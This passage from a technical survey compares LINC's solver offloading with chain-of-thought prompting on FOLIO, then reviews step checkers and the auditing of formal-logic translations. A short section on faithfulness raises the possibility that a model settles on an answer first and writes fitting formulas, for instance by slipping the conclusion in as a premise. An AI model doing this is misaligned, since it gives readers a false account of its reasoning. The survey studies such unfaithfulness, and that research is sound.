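About 42 of LINC's 50 errors were thus Uncertain answers to problems with a definite label. This fits the authors' explanation that the translations mostly lost information and seldom added any. CoT's 45 errors were more mixed. Roughly 25 were also Uncertain answers to problems with a definite label, as in the Greyhound problem. The other 20 or so were wrong answers of True or False, and about 16 of those were on problems labeled Uncertain, such as the ones about the platypus and Mike's visa. CoT answered True for False or the reverse only about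 four times.

CoT gave about 32 more definite answers than LINC, with a net increase of 17 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The extra answers were therefore right only slightly more than half the time. The gap in definite precision has a standard error of about five percentage points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, so its exact size is uncertain. But LINC's high precision agrees with Canoğlu and Qara's results for newer models on FOLIO.

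Voting probably adds to LINC's Uncertain answers, because translations that lose different facts all get the same label. If four of the ten formalizations keep everything the proof needs and each of the other six loses a different fact, Uncertain wins six votes to four.

The near tie in accuracy also depends on the mix of labels in the test set. About 66 of the 182 problems were labeled Uncertain. LINC got around 94% of these right and CoT 76%, so LINC got 12 more right. On the 116 True and False problems, LINC got 17 fewer right than CoT. At these rates, the two methods would tie if about 45% of the problems were Uncertain, and LINC would lead above that share.

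### Problem by problem

The most useful result in the paper is a table of four numbers, which sorts the problems by which method got them right.

| | LINC right | LINC wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT right | 108 | 29 | 137 |
| CoT wrong | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Total | 132 | 50 | 182 |

At least one method failed on 74 problems, and both failed on only 21 of these.

To check whether CoT's small lead could be chance, the authors used McNemar's test. The test ignores problems where both methods succeeded or both failed, because these say nothing about which is better. That leaves 53 problems. If the methods were equally good, each of the 53 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how unusual a split of 24 to 29 would then be:

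$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|24 - 29| - 1)^2}{24 + 29} = \frac{16}{53} \approx 0.30, \qquad p \approx 0.58.$$

Subtracting 1 is a standard correction for whole-number counts. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time, so the result gives no reason to prefer either.

However, this doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. With 53 problems, the split would have had to reach 18 to 35 to be significant at the usual 5% level. That corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about nine percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points. The test also assumes that the problems are independent, but in FOLIO about three conclusions typically share one set of premises.

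Oracle accuracy is the share of problems that at least one method answers correctly. Here it is 161 of 182, or 88%, which is 13 points above CoT alone. A second method that guessed at random among the three labels would be right on about 15 of CoT's 45 errors, which would already raise oracle accuracy to 84%. LINC was right on 24 of the 45, clearly better than guessing, but much of the gain from 75% to 88% comes from having two tries at a question with three possible answers.

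### A score for similar errors

Olausson and colleagues also measured how often two methods make the same mistake. For methods A and B, with right labels $R_i$ and answers $A_i$ and $B_i$ to problem $i$, their score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } A_i = B_i \neq R_i}{\text{number of problems with } A_i \neq R_i \text{ or } B_i \neq R_i}.$$

The numerator is the number of problems where both methods gave the same wrong label, and the denominator is the number where at least one was wrong. A score of 1 would mean that whenever one method was wrong, the other gave the same wrong label.

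The comparison included two other prompting methods. In one, GPT-4 gave the label immediately, and in the other, called Scratchpad, it wrote formulas and then chose the label without a solver. The mistakes of the three prompting methods had similarities of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 with each other, while LINC's mistakes had similarities of only 0.14, 0.21 and 0.22 with theirs. Changing the prompt therefore changed GPT-4's mistakes much less than handing the deduction to a solver did.

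For CoT and LINC the denominator is 74. The two methods both erred on the same 21 problems, and they gave the same wrong label on between 10 and 16 of these, depending on which of LINC's three values belongs to this pair.

If CoT's 45 errors and LINC's 50 had fallen on the problems independently, the expected overlap would have given a similarity score of about 0.15, or less once the wrong labels also had to match. LINC's mistakes are therefore far less similar to CoT's than another prompt's would be, but the score is not evidence that the two methods' mistakes overlap less than they would by chance.

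### Are the errors complementary?

The paper calls the two methods complementary. This could mean that they fail for different reasons, that they fail on different problems, or that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

The examples support well the claim that the two methods fail for different reasons, even on the five problems that both got wrong and that the authors consider fair. In all five, CoT failed to find a complicated chain of steps. LINC's failures varied. In one problem it used `NotLiveAtHome` in one place and the negation of `LiveAtHome` in another, and in a second it left out that Rose and Jerry are human. In two others none of its formulas ran, and in the last it misstated a conclusion.

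The other two meanings depend on how many shared errors chance alone would produce. The paper does not calculate this, but the paired table contains everything needed. CoT failed on 45 of the 182 problems. If that had no bearing on LINC's chances, LINC's 50 errors would include the same proportion of them:

$$\frac{45 \times 50}{182} \approx 12.4.$$

On the full set, LINC and CoT tended to fail on the same problems, presumably because some problems were harder for both. They shared 21 errors, compared with about 12 expected if their errors were independent. LINC solved 79% of the problems that CoT got right, but only 53% of those that CoT missed.

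Part of that difficulty came from the test set. Olausson and colleagues examined the 21 shared errors and found faults in 16 of the problems. Four of these contained a premise that was only a fragment, such as "Either Zaha Hadid's design style or Kelly Wearstler's design style." Two used "either" in an unclear sense. Four gave an animal's name without making clear that it was an animal. Five were mislabeled because of an incorrect formula, and one had a conclusion that probably named the wrong place. Without these 16, 166 problems remain, of which CoT gets 29 wrong and LINC gets 34 wrong. If the two methods' errors were independent, we would expect 5.9 shared errors, close to the 5 that remain.

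This makes the errors look independent, but the LINC paper reports no similar check of the 53 problems that only one method missed. Removing bad problems only from the group that both methods missed will make the overlap look smaller. That group probably does contain more of them, because a wrong label counts against both methods whenever both give the right answer. But ambiguous wording can easily put a problem among the 53 instead, if one method treats "either" as "one or both" and the other treats it as "exactly one".

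The line between a bad problem and a bad translation is also unclear. The LINC paper lists the failure to state that KiKi is an animal among LINC's errors, though it concedes that the problem is arguably ambiguous. Yet one of the paper's 16 exclusions rests only on a name that is implicitly an animal's. The five "fair" problems also include the one in which LINC should have known that Rose and Jerry are human.

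A later audit suggests that the 53 include some faulty problems. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked FOLIO's whole validation set by hand and corrected 17 labels, or 8.4%. They also found that 17.8% of the texts (each a single conclusion or a whole set of premises) were ambiguous and 42.5% had incorrect formulas. The LINC team had probably already removed some of the 17 mislabeled problems. The audit also used a later release of FOLIO with some changes in wording, so its corrections cannot simply be matched to the 53. Incorrect formulas don't always mean a wrong label. The premises of the Bonnie problem had misspelled predicates, a missing parenthesis and a misplaced variable, but its label was still Uncertain after all the corrections.

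The last two rows of the table show the estimated effect of a fuller check, assuming that a quarter or a half of the 53 unshared errors also came from faulty problems.

| Problems counted | CoT errors | LINC errors | Shared errors expected | Shared errors observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 182 | 45 | 50 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Without the 16 | 29 | 34 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Also without a quarter of the unshared errors | 23 | 27 | 4.1 | 5 |
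| Also without half of the unshared errors | 17 | 20 | 2.4 | 5 |

Any faulty problems among the 108 that both methods got right would raise the expected numbers slightly. With only five shared errors left, none of the last three rows shows a clear departure from independence. The numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the 16 faulty problems come in groups with the same premises, so one bad sentence can account for two or three shared errors.

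The two methods' errors were therefore roughly independent at best, and somewhat correlated on the problems as people actually use them. Independent errors still help anyone who wants to combine two methods. But "complementary" suggests something much stronger, that LINC does especially well on the problems CoT gets wrong, and nothing in the table shows that.

### Weaker models

LINC and CoT had similar scores with GPT-4, but LINC was well ahead with weaker models. With StarCoder+, which has 15.5 billion parameters, LINC scored 56.0% on FOLIO and CoT scored 41.8%. With GPT-3.5, LINC scored 62.6% and the best prompting method scored 54.9%. From StarCoder+ to GPT-4, LINC's score rose by about 17 points and CoT's by about 34. The similar scores with GPT-4 may therefore be due more to the timing of the test, when CoT had just caught up, than to the methods themselves.

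The StarCoder+ results have one advantage as evidence, because the team could search the model's training data and confirm that it contained neither FOLIO nor ProofWriter. They could not check the OpenAI models' training data.

The errors of CoT and LINC overlapped even less with StarCoder+ than with GPT-4. Judging by the label counts, this was probably because each method favored one label with StarCoder+, which answered True to most problems with CoT and Uncertain to most with LINC. If one method always answered True and another always answered Uncertain, they would never give the same wrong label, so their similarity score would be exactly 0. On a test with equal numbers of each label, their oracle accuracy would be 67%, even though their answers didn't depend on the problems. Low similarity is therefore good evidence that two methods are complementary only if both are also fairly accurate.

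### What the authors left open, and newer models

Olausson and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They tested one task, with short premises and a single conclusion. They expect translation to get harder with longer paragraphs, where more goes unsaid and the same information can take many logical forms. More premises also mean more chances for a translation error. They did not know whether CoT and offloading would differ in the same way in other systems, such as Logic-LM, though they guessed so. They did not test more elaborate prompting methods, which might have prevented some of CoT's failures, or let the model try to repair its formulas. Ten attempts per problem also took a lot of computation.

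The LINC study's largest limitation today is the age of its model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published the same kind of table, comparing CoT and an external solver on identical problems, for a current model. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) comes close by plotting which ProofWriter problems each of 11 methods missed. The plots show no apparent pattern in which problems are hard, but they don't include a count of the errors CoT shares with a solver method.

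Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the closest numbers in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*. They had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solve FOLIO and ProofWriter problems in three styles: prose, program code, and a table of the possible combinations of true and false statements. Exactly one style succeeded on 16.7% of the FOLIO problems and 35.8% of the ProofWriter problems. The researchers used no solver and the model did not run the code, so all three styles relied on the model's own deduction. For comparison, if three methods guessed at random among three labels, exactly one would be right 44% of the time.

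An automatic check by Zheng and colleagues attributed about 66% of the prose failures on FOLIO to reversed rules or to possibilities the model had failed to consider. The visa problem shows a reversed rule. The Rose and Jerry problem shows a neglected possibility, since Rose is either young or a student, and GPT-4 followed up only the case where she is a student. Zheng and colleagues also looked at the 13 problems that only the table of combinations had solved. Twelve of them required reasoning backwards from a false consequence, going through the alternatives in an "or" statement, or both. A solver does both mechanically, so a smaller and newer model was still making the kinds of mistake in prose that a solver would avoid if the translation were right.

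## Checking free-text reasoning step by step

A chain of thought can reach the right label by steps that don't support it. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both answer the same ProofWriter problem correctly. GPT-4o's steps prove the conclusion, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's chain twice introduces unsupported information and later contradicts the premises, and its remaining steps don't prove the conclusion. Lucky answers are common when there are only two or three labels, since a model that guesses between True and False is right half the time.

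To find out how CoT fails, researchers therefore have to examine the steps as well as the answer. That means settling four questions, which the Mira problem can illustrate.

- Is the step valid? Inferring from Mira's lamp that she owns a cat is invalid, even if she does own a cat.
- Does it use only the premises? The step from Mira's Siamese to a cat doesn't, sensible as it is.
- Does it help the proof? If the premises include "every librarian reads", the chain can correctly infer that Mira reads, which brings it no closer to the lamp.
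- Does the final answer match the chain? A chain can prove that Mira owns a lamp and then end with "False".

A chain can pass any of these and fail the others. The CoT failures in the LINC study (an invalid step, a failure to find a proof, and an answer that doesn't match the reasoning) fall under three of them.

### Single steps and whole proofs

Checking is easiest when the problems come with known proofs. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) presents PrOntoQA, a program that generates such problems. It creates a hierarchy of 3 to 10 concepts, some with properties. It then picks a starting concept and moves up the hierarchy for one, three or five steps, which form the proof. A simple grammar turns everything into English. In one problem, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and Fae is a cat. The question is whether Fae is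 not herbivorous. The proof goes from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous and doesn't use the sentence about mammals.

The grammar is simple enough for an ordinary parser to turn a model's sentences back into logic, without a language model to translate them. Saparov and He could then classify every step in three ways.

- Validity. A step is strictly valid if it follows by the one kind of inference that the known proofs use, which applies a rule to an individual. It is broadly valid if it needs another sound rule, as when "cats are mammals" follows from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals". Anything else is invalid, such as "every carnivore is a cat".
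- Atomicity. An atomic step makes one inference. "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal" is not atomic, because it skips the carnivores.
- Utility. A misleading step starts from facts in the known proof but leads away from it. After "Fae is a carnivore", the step "Fae is a mammal" is true and doesn't help.

The experiments date from September 2022 and used OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, with 400 problems for each of 48 combinations of settings. Only one model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented concepts such as "wumpus", about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. If invalid steps were the only obstacle, and occurred independently, about 74% of five-step proofs would avoid them. But when the premises appeared in the reverse of the order that the proof needed, accuracy on these problems fell to chance. (The 6% pools both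 orders, so the comparison is rough.)

The models' main difficulty was choosing which step to take. In each failed proof, Saparov and He looked for the first step that departed from the known proof. For text-davinci-002, this was usually a correct single deduction that wasn't part of the known proof. Smaller models more often went wrong first with an invalid or skipped step. The longer a chain stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Neither voting nor worked examples that showed backtracking from dead ends changed this pattern.

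Some later models also failed mainly by not completing a proof, including GPT-4 on FOLIO and the newer models that Canoğlu and Qara tested. But PrOntoQA never requires reasoning by cases, and in the Mixture-of-Thought study, missed cases and reversed rules accounted for most of the failures in free-text reasoning on FOLIO. Whether a model fails more at choosing steps or at carrying them out therefore depends partly on which inferences the problems require.

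Saparov and He also tested whether right answers are a good sign of right reasoning. Across the 48 experiments, the share of right labels tracked the share of right proofs well if skipped steps and additional sound rules counted as right, but poorly under the strict standard. They concluded that label accuracy is a suitable measure. However, this compares only averages. An experiment with 80% right labels and 80% right proofs can still include right labels with wrong proofs, as long as other problems have a right proof and a wrong label. Their definition also counts a proof as right if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if other steps in the chain are invalid.

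### Checkers for ordinary prose

PrOntoQA's parser can't read the varied English of FOLIO. Newer checkers use a language model to translate the reasoning into formulas, which a solver then tests.

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) has the model turn a whole reasoning text into one short program for Z3. The program contains the text's claims, definitions that connect its predicates and, optionally, common knowledge that the text doesn't state. FoVer raises an error if the claims contradict each other, if the added knowledge contradicts them, or if the model has included the conclusion in its own additions. Z3 then runs the usual two queries. The result applies to the conclusion, so it doesn't show which step was wrong.

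Two of the three test sets, ProofWriter and FOLIO, contain problems without any model-written reasoning, so FoVer does ordinary offloading on them. Only the third, REVEAL, tests it as a checker, because it contains chains written by language models, with human judgments of whether the logic is correct. Pei and colleagues sampled 120 answers to MuSiQue questions, which link concrete facts, and 120 to StrategyQA questions, which are more abstract and ambiguous. They compared FoVer with the same model judging each chain directly.

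| Questions and model | Direct judgment | FoVer, all chains | FoVer, programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 55.0% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 78.3% | 84.7% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| StrategyQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 68.3% | 82.8% |

FoVer did better on MuSiQue and worse on StrategyQA, where 28% of GPT-4o's programs didn't run. The last column somewhat overstates FoVer's accuracy, because texts that are easy to translate may also be easy to judge. When judging directly, the model often rejected correct chains, sometimes because it confused a false claim with a bad inference.

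Most of FoVer's own errors were typical of offloading. Its programs passed the wrong type of object to a predicate or used undeclared terms. In other cases, FoVer labeled a sound chain Uncertain because the chain left a fact unstated. Adding common knowledge raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 50.8% to 59.2% for GPT-4o and from 53.3% to 68.3% for Claude. But the added knowledge can also make FoVer miss errors, because it can fill a gap that the chain itself should have filled. If a chain may use only the premises, the step from Siamese to cat is an error, but FoVer can supply the missing fact and accept the step.

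*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks the steps one at a time. It translates each step and tests whether the step follows from or contradicts what the chain has established so far. If neither holds, the model looks for a supporting premise in the source text or in common sense, and the step passes if it follows once that premise is added. Steps that fail are labelled as contradiction, ungrounded or untranslatable. In an optional last stage, a language model judges whether the added premises are acceptable.

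In the VeriCoT paper's example, a chain states that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. The claim "Charlie is at most 15" would be unsupported by these formulas but consistent with them, because a 15-year-old is also at most 18. Its correct label is therefore "ungrounded", although the paper calls it a contradiction, and the step fails under either label.

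On ProofWriter, 45.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains passed VeriCoT's check, and 94.1% of those ended in the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all chains. The paper calls the 94.1% "precision", but it measures correct answers, not correct steps. The same figures imply that about 61% of the chains that failed the check also had the right answer. Presumably some of these were lucky and others were sound chains that VeriCoT couldn't verify, but the scores don't separate the two. When the model revised its failed chains using VeriCoT's reports, the pass rate rose to 60.1%, but the share of all chains with the right answer fell slightly, to 74.1%.

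*Beyond Correctness* comes closest to answering all four questions. Its system, MATP, uses GPT-4o to translate the premises, the conclusion and all the steps together, which helps to keep the predicates consistent. The prover Vampire then tests each step against the problem's premises and labels it True, False or Unknown. Finally, MATP checks whether the true steps alone prove the right label. This distinguishes a right answer with a full proof from one whose steps are all true but prove too little, and from one with false steps and no proof.

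MATP compares each step with the premises, not with the preceding steps, so an intermediate fact that the model guessed correctly still passes. The final test is informative only if the collected steps exclude the chain's own statement of the conclusion, because any statement follows from itself.

| Checker | What it tests | What the reasoning may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Each step | The premises and earlier steps |
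| FoVer | The conclusion of the whole text | The text's claims, plus definitions and common knowledge from the model |
| VeriCoT | Each step | Earlier steps, plus premises that the model finds or supplies |
| MATP | Each step, then the whole chain | The premises for a step, and the true steps for the chain |

Zheng, Li and colleagues measured MATP's accuracy on 600 chains whose steps they had labeled by hand. They used macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives the three step labels equal weight. MATP scored 94% on a later version of PrOntoQA, 91% on ProofWriter and 84% on FOLIO. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the steps itself, scored 45% to 49% and often confused False with Unknown.

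But MATP needs the right answer in advance. If the solver's label for the conclusion disagrees with the official one, MATP discards the translation and tries again, up to three attempts in all. It can therefore grade chains only when the answer is already known, as on a benchmark. Even with these retries, only 71% of the FOLIO translations that ran agreed with the official label. Over 10,830 chains from ten models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote more coherent chains than general models with similar answer accuracy. Label accuracy alone would not show this difference, contrary to what Saparov and He inferred from their averages.

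Both PrOntoQA and the MATP tests leave out problems whose correct label is Uncertain. That label means that no proof exists, which no sequence of valid steps from the premises can show. So the best evidence on step checking doesn't cover the problems on which GPT-4, using chain-of-thought prompting, gave most of its wrong True or False answers in the LINC study.

### Sound steps that fail the check

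A checker that translates prose into logic is prone to the same translation errors as offloading the reasoning to a solver. The solver may reject a sound step because it was badly translated, or accept a flawed step because the translation accidentally corrected it.

When the solver tests a step, the step's formula is the conclusion, so a formula that is too strong can make a sound step fail, and one that is too weak can let a bad step pass. These effects reverse when later steps use the formula as a premise.

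*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes these failures in a related task, finding loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true before a loop starts and after each pass through it. In the paper's system, LORIS, a language model proposes invariants and a verification tool called Frama-C tests them. If the test fails, the model writes a proof in prose, a separate session translates each step into "if … then" formulas, and a solver checks the formulas for the flaw. One proof went from "j is greater than m" to "j equals m + 1". The solver rejected this step because j could be larger than m + 1, and the model then added the missing upper limit on j.

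Li and colleagues read 108 translated steps from ten runs with GPT-4.1 and judged 90 of them (83%) correct. Only two of the ten proofs had every step translated correctly. They describe three main causes of the translation errors.

- Case analysis. A sentence that only divides the problem into cases, such as x > 4 and x ≤ 4, acquired the goal of the whole proof as its conclusion. The formula was then invalid although the sentence was fine.
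- Program updates. The model wrote the instruction to increase x by one as the equation x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. As the "if" part of a formula, this makes any conclusion follow.
- Missing context. The model left out a limit that the proof had already established, so a correct step looked like a leap.

The first and third produce false alarms, and the second can also hide a real error. Li and colleagues don't count false alarms and misses separately. This matters little for their purpose, because Frama-C makes the final check on every invariant and a bad report only wastes time. But when a model answers a deduction problem in prose, there is no independent test of the answer.

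A rough calculation shows that false alarms can outnumber the real errors a checker finds. Suppose 6 of 100 steps are invalid, as in PrOntoQA, and 17% of steps are mistranslated, as in LORIS. If half of the mistranslations make a valid step fail the check, the checker raises about 8 false alarms. Even if it catches all 6 invalid steps, more than half of the steps it flags are valid. This share grows as models reason better, unless translation also improves.

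The same problem arises with human-written proofs. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked P-FOLIO, which adds human-written proofs to FOLIO. Each step in these proofs cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. After dropping problems whose official formulas didn't parse or didn't support the label, they kept 386 proofs of True or False answers. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps into formulas, with instructions not to correct anything, and Z3 tested whether each step followed from the cited premises and steps alone.

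| Result for the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited support | 1,075 |
| Follows only from the problem's full premises | 191 |
| Follows from neither, because of the writer's reasoning | 21 |
| Follows from neither, because of the translation | 11 |
| Follows from neither, because of FOLIO's own formulas | 7 |

Z3 rejected 230 steps, but only 21 of them (9%) were confirmed reasoning errors. Most of the others appear to have incomplete citations. For example, one writer inferred that some German politician had sat in two parliaments but cited only the premise about the parliaments, not the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician. Ansari and Liza classified only the last 39 steps by hand, so a few of the other 191 may have other causes.

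One of the 21 real errors concerns a song by Harry Styles. According to the premise, at least one of these descriptions of the song is false: it is classical music, Max listens to it, and it is from the 12th century. The writer concluded that the song is not from the 12th century, which doesn't follow because the false description could be one of the others. In one of the 11 translation errors, the writer correctly restated that Wildfeed is a program, but o3-mini's formula failed because it treated "Wildfeed" as the name of a thing, while FOLIO's formulas treat it as a property that something has.

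Accepted steps also need checking. Ansari and Liza read 50 of them and found 46 faithful translations, three that claimed more than the original sentence, and one that changed its meaning. Only 202 of the 386 human proofs passed every check. When a model's chain differs from a human proof, the error may be in the proof, so scores based on how closely the two agree are less reliable.

### What the written chain leaves out

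Even with a perfect translation, a step checker can't show whether the text records how the model reached its answer, because it checks only the text. The model may have settled on an answer before writing the chain, or done part of the reasoning without writing it down. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, which is a different meaning from "faithful" in "faithful formalization".

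Results on PrOntoQA hint that models do some reasoning they don't write down. When the concepts were real and the statements about them true, text-davinci-002 did just as well on five-step problems as on three-step ones. With invented concepts, it did worse as proofs got longer. Saparov and He attribute the difference to background knowledge that let the model skip steps. A model that has learned from its training data what cats eat can answer the question about Fae without the premises and still write a flawless proof. Every step would be valid, relevant and based on the premises, but the answer wouldn't depend on the proof. Invented concepts remove this particular shortcut, so a valid chain about wumpuses is better evidence of reasoning than a valid chain about cats.

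The opposite mismatch, a wrong answer after correct steps, is easier to spot. When Claude Sonnet 4 made this error in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, its answers did not come from reading the chain correctly. A checker that tests only the steps would approve such chains, so it also has to compare the final answer with what the steps establish.

In the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, written steps helped only when they came before the answer, so they must have contributed something to it. They probably contribute less on problems that a model can solve without them, so chains of thought may be least faithful on easy problems.

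A more direct test is to change a step in the middle of a chain, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same when the new step should have reversed it, the model probably wasn't relying on that step, though it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. Checking whether a finished chain is valid doesn't show whether the model used it, because the text would be the same either way.

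LORIS shows that a chain of reasoning can be useful even if it is unfaithful, because an error in the chain can point to a real gap in the answer. The model first proposes invariants, then writes a proof when asked to justify them. Li and colleagues describe these proofs as the model's "thinking process", but they may not match whatever led to the proposal. Still, across five models, about 73% of the rounds of feedback on such proofs brought the invariants closer to the correct ones.

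Offloading avoids part of this problem. The solver computes the label from the formulas, so the formulas always explain the label. They don't explain why the model chose them, and a model that has already guessed the answer could write formulas to fit, for instance by adding the conclusion as a premise. FoVer tests for this, and Pei and colleagues found no case of it in their experiments. If a model did this, a reader could find the extra premise in the formulas, but a reader can't check reasoning that a model never writes down.

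## Auditing the translation into formal logic

Auditing a formalization means checking, in order, whether it runs, whether it gives the right answer, and whether it has the same meaning as the text. A program can check the first, and also the second if someone supplies the right label. The third requires comparing formulas with English, which no program can do with certainty.

### Execution rate and executable accuracy

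The execution rate is the share of formalizations that the solver can run at all, and executable accuracy is the share of those that give the right answer. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, write the two measures as follows. For problem $j$ out of $N$, let $e_j$ be 1 if the formalization runs and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

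$$\text{execution rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e_j, \qquad \text{executable accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{j} e_j c_j}{\sum_{j} e_j}.$$

If a formalization that doesn't run counts as a wrong answer, overall accuracy is the share of formalizations that run multiplied by the accuracy among those that run. It helps to report the two rates separately because two pipelines could have the same overall accuracy even if one produces more formalizations that don't run and the other produces more that run but give wrong answers.

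| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 |
| Formalizations that run | 95 | 60 |
| Right answers | 57 | 57 |
| Execution rate | 95% | 60% |
| Executable accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 57% | 57% |

Pipeline A's formulas nearly always run but often give a wrong answer. Fixing every syntax error would therefore add at most five right answers for A, compared with up to 40 for Pipeline B. The tie also depends on the scoring rule. If each pipeline guessed among three labels whenever its formulas failed to run, as some published systems do, A would score about 59% and B about 70%.

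The formulas that run may come from the easier problems, which would inflate pipeline B's 95%. What counts as running also varies. When Ni and colleagues use their filter for contradictory and ambiguous formalizations, any that it rejects count as not having run.

For strong recent models, formalizations that fail to run are no longer the main obstacle. Ni and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5 ten attempts at each puzzle from a law school admission test, and both models produced at least one usable formalization for more than 99% of the puzzles. Of the resulting answers, 94% were right for DeepSeek-R1 and 96% for Kimi-K2.5.

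A right answer is weak evidence of a faithful formalization. A pipeline that left out every premise would have an execution rate of 100% and would answer Uncertain almost every time. It would score about 34% on the 203 FOLIO problems that Kim and colleagues used, because 69 of them are labeled Uncertain. FOLIO's own formulas are a less extreme example of correct labels hiding bad formalizations. Although 42.5% of the texts have incorrect formulas, Brunello and colleagues found in their audit that the labels Z3 derived from the original formulas differed from the official ones only 18% of the time. Many of the incorrect formulas therefore still produced the official label.

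Brunello and colleagues add in their survey that a wrong answer doesn't show which sentence the model mistranslated. They suggest testing each set of premises with several conclusions that depend on different premises, which makes a wrong formula easier to detect.

### Kinds of translation error

Kim and colleagues sort translation errors into mistranslation, fabrication, omission and contradiction. The table applies their categories to a problem with one premise, "every librarian reads", and the conclusion that Mira reads. The faithful translation of the premise is `all x. (Librarian(x) -> Reads(x))`. Every translated premise is an axiom, meaning a formula that a proof may use without proving it.

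| Error | Faulty formula | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | `all x. (Librarian(x) & Reads(x))` | Everyone is a librarian and reads |
| Wrong quantifier | `exists x. (Librarian(x) -> Reads(x))` | Someone either reads or is not a librarian |
| Wrong direction | `all x. (Reads(x) -> Librarian(x))` | Everyone who reads is a librarian |
| Wrong scope | `(all x. Librarian(x)) -> (all x. Reads(x))` | If everyone is a librarian, everyone reads |
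| Wrong negation | `all x. (Librarian(x) -> -Reads(x))` | No librarian reads |
| Wrong predicate | `all x. (Librarian(x) -> Writes(x))` | Every librarian writes |
| Missing premise | (no formula) | Nothing |
| Dropped condition | `all x. Reads(x)` | Everyone reads |
| Added axiom | `Librarian(Mira)`, beside the faithful rule | Mira is a librarian |
| Conclusion as axiom | `Reads(Mira)` | Mira reads |
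| Contradiction | `Librarian(Mira) & -Librarian(Mira)` | Mira is and is not a librarian |

The right label is Uncertain, because the text doesn't say whether Mira is a librarian. Five of the eleven errors change it to True: the wrong connective, the dropped condition, both kinds of added axiom, and the contradiction. The other six leave it at Uncertain, so checking only the answer would miss them.

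The last two kinds of mistranslation are a wrong name and swapped arguments, such as `Trained(Tom, Mira)` for "Mira trained Tom". Kim and colleagues take seven of their eight kinds of mistranslation from a 2008 study by Barker-Plummer and colleagues, who analysed about 604,000 wrong translations by students. The eighth, the wrong quantifier, comes from a 2024 study of language models. Models and students therefore make many of the same kinds of mistake, though not necessarily equally often. Both earlier studies dealt with single sentences, which have no other premises to leave out, add to or contradict, so Kim and colleagues added those categories themselves.

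### The choice of solver and language

Each solver has its own input language, and a model may write one better than another. In *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) had four models of the time translate the same problems for three solvers, with one worked example and no chance to repair errors. Besides Z3 and Prover9, they tested Pyke, a rule engine that handles facts and simple rules but has no exclusive "either … or", so it could not be used for FOLIO. The table gives some of their results. Executable accuracy is overall accuracy divided by the execution rate.

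| Model and test set | Solver | Execution rate | Executable accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-world ProofWriter | Z3 | 75.0% | 98.9% | 74.2% |
| | Prover9 | 97.3% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| | Pyke | 99.8% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, open-world ProofWriter | Z3 | 93.0% | 97.8% | 91.0% |
| | Prover9 | 86.8% | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, FOLIO | Z3 | 40.0% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
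| | Prover9 | 84.0% | 79.2% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o scored similarly on ProofWriter with Z3 and Pyke, but its errors differed. A quarter of the Z3 formalizations didn't run, but nearly all the others gave the right answer, while the Pyke formalizations almost always ran and were wrong a fifth of the time. Z3's accuracy among formalizations that ran is high partly because Lam and colleagues count contradictory Z3 formulas as failures to run. No solver was best for every model, since GPT-4o did better with Prover9 and Gemini with Z3.

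A single repeated syntax error can sharply lower the execution rate. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM, one of the 2023 systems, on ProofWriter, GPT-3.5 kept leaving a bracket off one command, and the rate fell from 99% to 20%.

The best language also depends on the type of problem. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate LogicalDeduction, a set of five-choice puzzles about the order of objects, into three languages.

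| Language and solver | Execution rate | Executable accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming, Pyke | 74.3% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| First-order logic, Prover9 | 32.0% | 88.8% | 42.0% |
| Satisfiability constraints, Z3 | 93.7% | 94.7% | 90.0% |

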